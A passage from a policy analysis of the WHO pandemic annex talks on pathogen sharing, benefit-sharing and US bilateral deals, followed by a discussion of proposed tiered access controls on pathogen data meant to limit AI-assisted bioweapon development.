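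Critics of the EU's design focus on the green pathway. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network told Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, that it lets users obtain materials with no benefit-sharing conditions and so violates the "equal footing" in Article 12. In the orange pathway, Shashikant and Ramakrishnan found no deadline for signing and no penalty for a company that never signs. EU rules under the Nagoya Protocol allow a similar delay in emergencies but set a deadline.

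The EU replies that no country has to choose the green pathway, and that critics should compare its design with today's fragmented arrangements instead of an ideal system that companies might not join. Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention also favours a hybrid. She notes that scientists used a range of databases in recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks, and argues that a system that reflects this could draw benefits from more sources. But her conditions include enforceable benefit-sharing obligations, which the green pathway does not provide.

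The freedom to choose may also be worth less than it seems. If Zambia chose red and a neighbour found the same virus a week later and chose green, companies would go to the neighbour. Zambia would have accepted delay and gained little, since WHO would distribute any pandemic vaccine by need. Each country would have a reason to choose green and hope that others insisted on contracts. The federated model avoids this only if every country that finds the virus keeps its sequences inside the system.

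### Tying benefits to the sale of products

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a non-profit that works on intellectual property and access to medicines, thinks both designs put the obligation in the wrong place. In KEI's briefing note, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) argues that access to data gives little leverage because companies can often get the pathogen or its sequence elsewhere. After Edward Holmes posted a SARS-CoV-2 genome in January 2020, for example, vaccine makers could obtain it without signing anything. Love also argues that proving which sequence a company used may be technically impractical, and that restrictions on data impede the research that produces vaccines.

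KEI's *IGWG 7* (2026) proposes an alternative that would oblige governments to require any company applying to register or sell a pandemic product to show a binding agreement with WHO on access to it, on the terms of Article 12. The requirement would apply whether or not the company had used data from the PABS system, but only to products for the pathogen in question. Scientists could then share sequences without restriction, and WHO would not need to trace the sequences to secure vaccines.

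In November 2026, Pakistan, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean region, replied to the argument about leverage. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes its statement that "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". This is somewhat persuasive for physical samples, which companies may struggle to find elsewhere, and for firms that want to avoid legal disputes. It is less persuasive for a sequence that anyone can download from a public archive within hours.

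KEI's plan has a different weakness. During a pandemic, a regulator would have to be willing to keep a vaccine from its own country's voters because the maker had not signed with WHO. Companies would have little to fear from a small country's threat, so the plan needs large markets such as the EU, China and India to take part. It also offers nothing to governments that want control over their pathogens for its own sake. Still, it looks like a more enforceable way to get vaccines to poor countries than either design tabled in July, because a company that obtained a sequence in secret would still have to sell its vaccine openly.

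### The United States and its bilateral deals

President Trump ordered the United States out of WHO on 20 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The Pandemic Agreement is open to all states, so the country could still join. American manufacturers could also sign contracts with WHO on their own. But under Article 12 the annex should facilitate vaccine exports, and this provision would not bind a government that stayed out of the agreement.

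The United States has meanwhile sought pathogens directly, making health aid to several African countries in late 2025 conditional on agreements to share specimens and sequence data. Health Policy Watch reported that the drafts gave a country five days to hand these over and let the US government pass them to up to ten entities that could help develop tests, vaccines or treatments. The drafts did not require those recipients to share what they make. The supplying country would be next in line for products after the United States, subject to available funds, and the US would make "best efforts" to secure it a price no higher than its own.

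If Zambia signed on those terms, American companies could get a new coronavirus from Zambia within a week, without a contract with WHO. Under the draft, taking part in a multilateral system "shall not prejudice" compliance with the bilateral one. One such deal would defeat the federated model for that virus, because the model works only if no copy exists outside the nodes. The EU's non-exclusive design could accommodate the deal, but some companies would then owe nothing.

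African governments have been pursuing both a WHO system and bilateral deals with the United States. Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement* reported that Zimbabwe, speaking for 50 African states at the WHO talks, said pathogens and sequences should flow "exclusively" through WHO's system. Yet Zimbabwe, Zambia, Kenya, Uganda and others were also negotiating with Washington. Many of them had lost US money that their health systems relied on, and vaccines promised for a future pandemic would not help them pay for clinics now. South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025) warned that the deals would leave African countries more vulnerable in the next pandemic. Mugambi Laibuta, a Kenyan advocate, advised the government that Kenya's draft violated the constitution. These criticisms concern the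 drafts, and governments may have changed the terms before signing.

### Where the talks stand

The negotiators were supposed to deliver the annex in May 2026, but the World Health Assembly gave them another year, with the option of a special session if they finished sooner.

The September round narrowed some gaps. In *WHO*, another Third World Network report, Ramakrishnan (2026) describes states converging on the steps a country would take after discovering a pathogen. It would assess the risk, notify WHO, make the material and sequence available through designated bodies and attach persistent identifiers to both. States did not agree on whether these steps would be legal duties. Many developed countries want countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. Other states want to assess the risk first, because a virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate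 threat to people. One delegate from a developing country said developing countries could not accept a duty to share while developed countries refused access contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak.

In November the co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes of Brazil, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits. But nine rounds of negotiations since July 2025 had not produced an agreement, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Further rounds are due in January, February and March 2027, and member states have committed to finishing in time for the Assembly that May.

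Countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. The agreement then enters into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. WHO's tobacco treaty needed only 40 ratifications and entered into force about 20 months after it opened for signature, so even if negotiators meet the May deadline, manufacturers may have no obligations under Article 12 until 2029.

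## Restricting pathogen data to limit the misuse of AI

WHO negotiators are arguing over what users of pathogen data should owe in return. Some biosecurity researchers are more worried about who the users are, since a person who wants to make a biological weapon with the help of AI can often download the same data as a vaccine developer. After a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent the use of AI for bioweapons, which called for a system to control access to data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposes how such a system might work. Governments and research funders would restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data and keep almost all other biological data open.

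### Why control data instead of models

Biological AI models learn patterns from genetic sequences or protein structures, much as language models learn from text. Their capabilities depend heavily on their training data. The fear is that a model trained on enough relevant data could help someone design a virus that spreads more easily or evades immunity.

Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, the article's senior author, explained the focus on data in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with Cognitive Revolution. Academics who work on biological AI build on each other's openly shared models, so restricting models would disrupt much ordinary research. Functional data, which link a pathogen's genetic changes to their effects, are easier to control. Producing them takes money, expertise and a laboratory, and Pannu thinks perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer produce the most sensitive kind.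 But the controls must be in place before the data are released, because nobody can recall a dataset once it is on the open web. Pannu also told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, that developers now have to guess which viral data to leave out of training because they have no expert guidance.

Others want to control the AI tools as well. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (Turner, 2026) discusses one such plan, from the non-profit NTI. Stephen Turner, an academic at the University of Virginia, likes the plan but doubts that university laboratories will adopt it, because promotion committees reward researchers for releasing their models openly. This supports Pannu's view that it is hard to start by controlling models.

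Pannu is mainly concerned about small groups and lone actors, because a state that released a pandemic virus would struggle to protect its own population. Even minor barriers could stop some of these smaller actors. The controls would be much less effective against a state that can run its own experiments.

### The five tiers

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which rank data by how much they could add to dangerous AI capabilities. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

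| Tier | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything outside the other tiers | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants) | Managed access, with activity logs and limits on how fast users can download |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity, with hardware keys and watermarked data |
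| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use, with work in a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants in which such traits are stronger than in known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening, with closer monitoring in a trusted research environment |

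An ordinary surveillance sequence, such as a flu genome from a hospital patient, falls in BDL-1. As Pannu describes it, users at this level would need an account and some check that they are legitimate researchers. This is similar to GISAID's registered access, but it would end anonymous access to new BDL-1 sequences in INSDC's archives. Functional data fall in BDL-2, BDL-3 or BDL-4, depending on the virus family and the trait. The restricted tiers cover only viruses, so bacterial genomes, such as those of tuberculosis bacteria, would stay fully open.

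Pannu guesses that about 99 per cent of biological data would be in BDL-0, though nobody keeps track of such datasets. The restrictions would therefore affect little of biology as a whole, but people who study human and animal viruses would need an account for nearly every new sequence.

The boundary between BDL-1 and the higher tiers also needs a clearer definition. BDL-3 includes sequences with "functional annotations" from viruses that can cause disease in humans. The term presumably refers to measured traits such as transmissibility, but public archives already label the genes in a sequence with the proteins they encode, and a strict official could count those labels as functional annotations. Bloomfield and colleagues say their categories are preliminary and that regulators would have to specify virus families, data types and quantities.

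### What happened when developers left out viral data

The best evidence that such controls could work comes from two developers who chose to leave viral data out of training. EvolutionaryScale trained one version of its protein model ESM3 with viral proteins and one without, then compared them on the same tasks. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the version without viral proteins did noticeably worse on tasks about viruses, but they do not give the size of the difference. This is a fairly direct test because it compares versions of the same model.

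The Evo 2 team excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from the DNA used to train the model. Evo 2 then did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. Pannu, who worked on the model, told Cognitive Revolution that its performance was "effectively random". But the team did not train an unfiltered version, so it could only compare the viral results with the model's results in other areas of biology, where the tasks may have been easier. Further training can restore some of the lost ability.

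*ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 models trained on genetic sequences and found that the diversity of species in the training data mattered more than model size.

This evidence does not match the proposal, because the ESM3 and Evo 2 teams withheld protein and genome sequences, which belong mostly in BDL-1, while the strictest controls would apply to functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they assume functional data matter most. They reason that cells and bodies are too complex for anyone to predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. They also note that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and say that the tiers would need revision if models turn out to generalise well from sequences.

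The two teams also removed whole categories of data, whereas the proposal covers only newly created data. Millions of viral sequences are already public, and developers can download them. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites critics who doubt that excluding pathogen data would limit dangerous capabilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

The objection is weaker for functional data, because much less of it exists. Few of the millions of viral sequences in databases come with detailed measurements of traits such as infectivity, according to Turner's summary of a 2025 report by the US National Academies, *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (Turner, 2026). The National Academies thought this shortage was a major reason why the models of the time could not reliably design new pathogens. If so, controls on new functional data could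 make a real difference, while requiring an account to access one more flu genome would make very little. The National Academies nevertheless advised against broad restrictions, and recommended investing in public data and monitoring for worrying new datasets.

### Newer results on proteins

In February 2026 Pannu told Axios that the concern was models trained specifically on biological data, not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. That distinction has since become less clear. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code.

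In one laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their target, with at least one success for each target. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, compared this with the 19 per cent that RFdiffusion's developers had originally reported for that specialised design model.

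These results are about proteins and do not show that GPT-6 can design a virus. A protein of this kind only has to attach to its target, whereas a virus has to enter cells, copy itself, escape the immune system and reach another host. Protein design also has unusually good public data, including about 200,000 experimentally determined structures. The results do suggest that rules aimed only at developers of specialised biological models would soon be out of date. Controls on the data would avoid this problem because they would apply to any developer.

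A large release of viral protein models in September 2026 shows how far current practice is from the proposed tiers. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, on the proteins of 2,812 viruses from 23 families that infect humans. They predicted how proteins might fit together in about 1.7 million pairs and had high confidence in about 8,000 of the results. Anyone can download the full dataset in bulk. The Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which helped choose the viruses, says in *Epidemic preparedness boost with new AI-generated knowledge on virus proteins* that such models were previously available for only a handful of viruses.

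BDL-1 expressly includes structures that software predicts from sequences, so under the proposal users would have needed an account to see these. Restricting the structures would probably have achieved little while the sequences stayed open, because anyone with enough computing power could repeat the predictions. The collaboration also included CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, so at least some people who work on pandemic preparedness thought open release was worth the risk.

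### What open data give AI-assisted research

Restrictions would also affect the scientists who use AI to prepare for outbreaks. In *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents can find viral sequences in the US public archives. Their benchmark, VirBench, has 120 queries with answers that people worked out by hand. For example, an agent might have to count the sequences of a certain virus collected in Africa between 2020 and 2025. A team that develops diagnostic tests contributed 58 of the queries from its own work.

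Six AI systems tried each query three times. Their average accuracy ranged from 16.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 91.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, both since superseded. When the researchers told the systems to use a purpose-built retrieval tool, accuracy ranged from 90.0 to 99.7 per cent. Agents with a good tool can therefore do the tedious first step of designing a test or tracking a variant with few errors. However, VirBench tests only whether they can count records, and does not compare open databases with registered ones.

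An agent could work through a registered account, but the BDL-1 limits on download speed would slow it down on large collections, and the monitoring for unusual activity might wrongly flag it as copying the database. A database could exempt approved projects, but GISAID's data feeds were exemptions of this kind, and several projects lost access to them.

### Delay in an outbreak

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, Turner (2026) imagines that the tiers had been in force in January 2020. The first SARS-CoV-2 genome became public on 10 January, before most governments had begun to respond. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters cells, and vaccine developers used such data to choose their candidates before WHO declared a pandemic in March. Turner thinks that much of this functional data would have fallen in BDL-3 or even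 BDL-4.

The *Science* article anticipates the problem and recommends expert panels that could lift restrictions during an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues say more firmly that policymakers should remove the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Turner replies that in January 2020 a decision would have been needed before anyone knew how serious the virus was, and perhaps before the panel had met. An automatic trigger would avoid waiting for a meeting, but it would have to take effect early. WHO did not declare an international emergency until 30 January, almost three weeks after the genome was published.

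The exception might also miss some of the data that researchers need most. Pannu pointed out in the interview that COVID-19 vaccine developers knew which viral protein to target because of years of work on the earlier SARS virus. An exception for the new virus would not necessarily cover functional data on its relatives. Researchers with prior approval could still have used those data in a trusted research environment, but a group new to coronaviruses would have had to apply for access.

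The emergency exception also carries a risk, because data on a virus that has just caused an outbreak would stay public after the emergency ends. Turner still considers the framework thoughtful and wants its exceptions to work quickly and without committees.

### Who would decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board itself would review the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body, and the rules would cover private companies as well as laboratories with government grants.

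The deadlines and appeals are meant to avoid problems seen at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees control access to human genetic data. Those committees can take months, some scientists have called their decisions arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The authors would let NIH write interim rules if Congress is slow, but they do not want the main funder of biological research to oversee it permanently.

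A US board could probably control much of the most sensitive data, because US laboratories generate most of it, according to the interview notes for *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*. The board would have far less control over surveillance sequences, which come from all over the world. If the US government required accounts at GenBank, users could still download the same sequences anonymously from the European and Japanese archives. BDL-1 would therefore need an international agreement almost from the start, whereas the United States could start the higher tiers on its own.

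The higher tiers would be expensive. Trusted research environments for health records already exist, such as OpenSAFELY in England, but training a large AI model takes far more computing power, and the authors concede that existing environments do not operate at that scale. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. Laboratories in poorer countries would need similar help from another funder.

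### Registration for security and for benefit-sharing

Biosecurity researchers and many developing countries both want users to register, but for different purposes, so one account may not serve both. In a benefit-sharing system, registration binds the user to a contract, which matters most when the user has a product to sell. WHO would want as many companies as possible to sign up, because each one is a potential source of vaccines.

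A contract does little to stop someone who is planning an attack and would agree to any terms. For registration to improve security, the database has to screen people before they get the data and turn some of them away. *Know your scientist* proposes that research institutions vouch for people who use biological AI tools, and databases could require the same for their users. This would be easy for staff at a large university but harder for the volunteers who track new variants, or for a scientist at a small laboratory in the country that supplied the virus. Governments that agreed to share pathogens "on an equal footing" would have good reason to object if their own scientists failed the check.

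Identity checks also need enforcement. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend hidden markers like those GISAID planted in its data, but GISAID's markers revealed a leak only after people without accounts had the data. Late detection may be tolerable when the aim is to protect a depositor's credit, but it would be a serious failure for BDL-4 data.

The Africa Group's federated model would reduce this risk because its nodes, much like trusted research environments, return results instead of sequences. A node could check a user's identity, hold the user to a benefit-sharing contract and screen the proposed analysis for danger. It would need both lawyers and biologists, and many of the countries that might host a node have few of either to spare.
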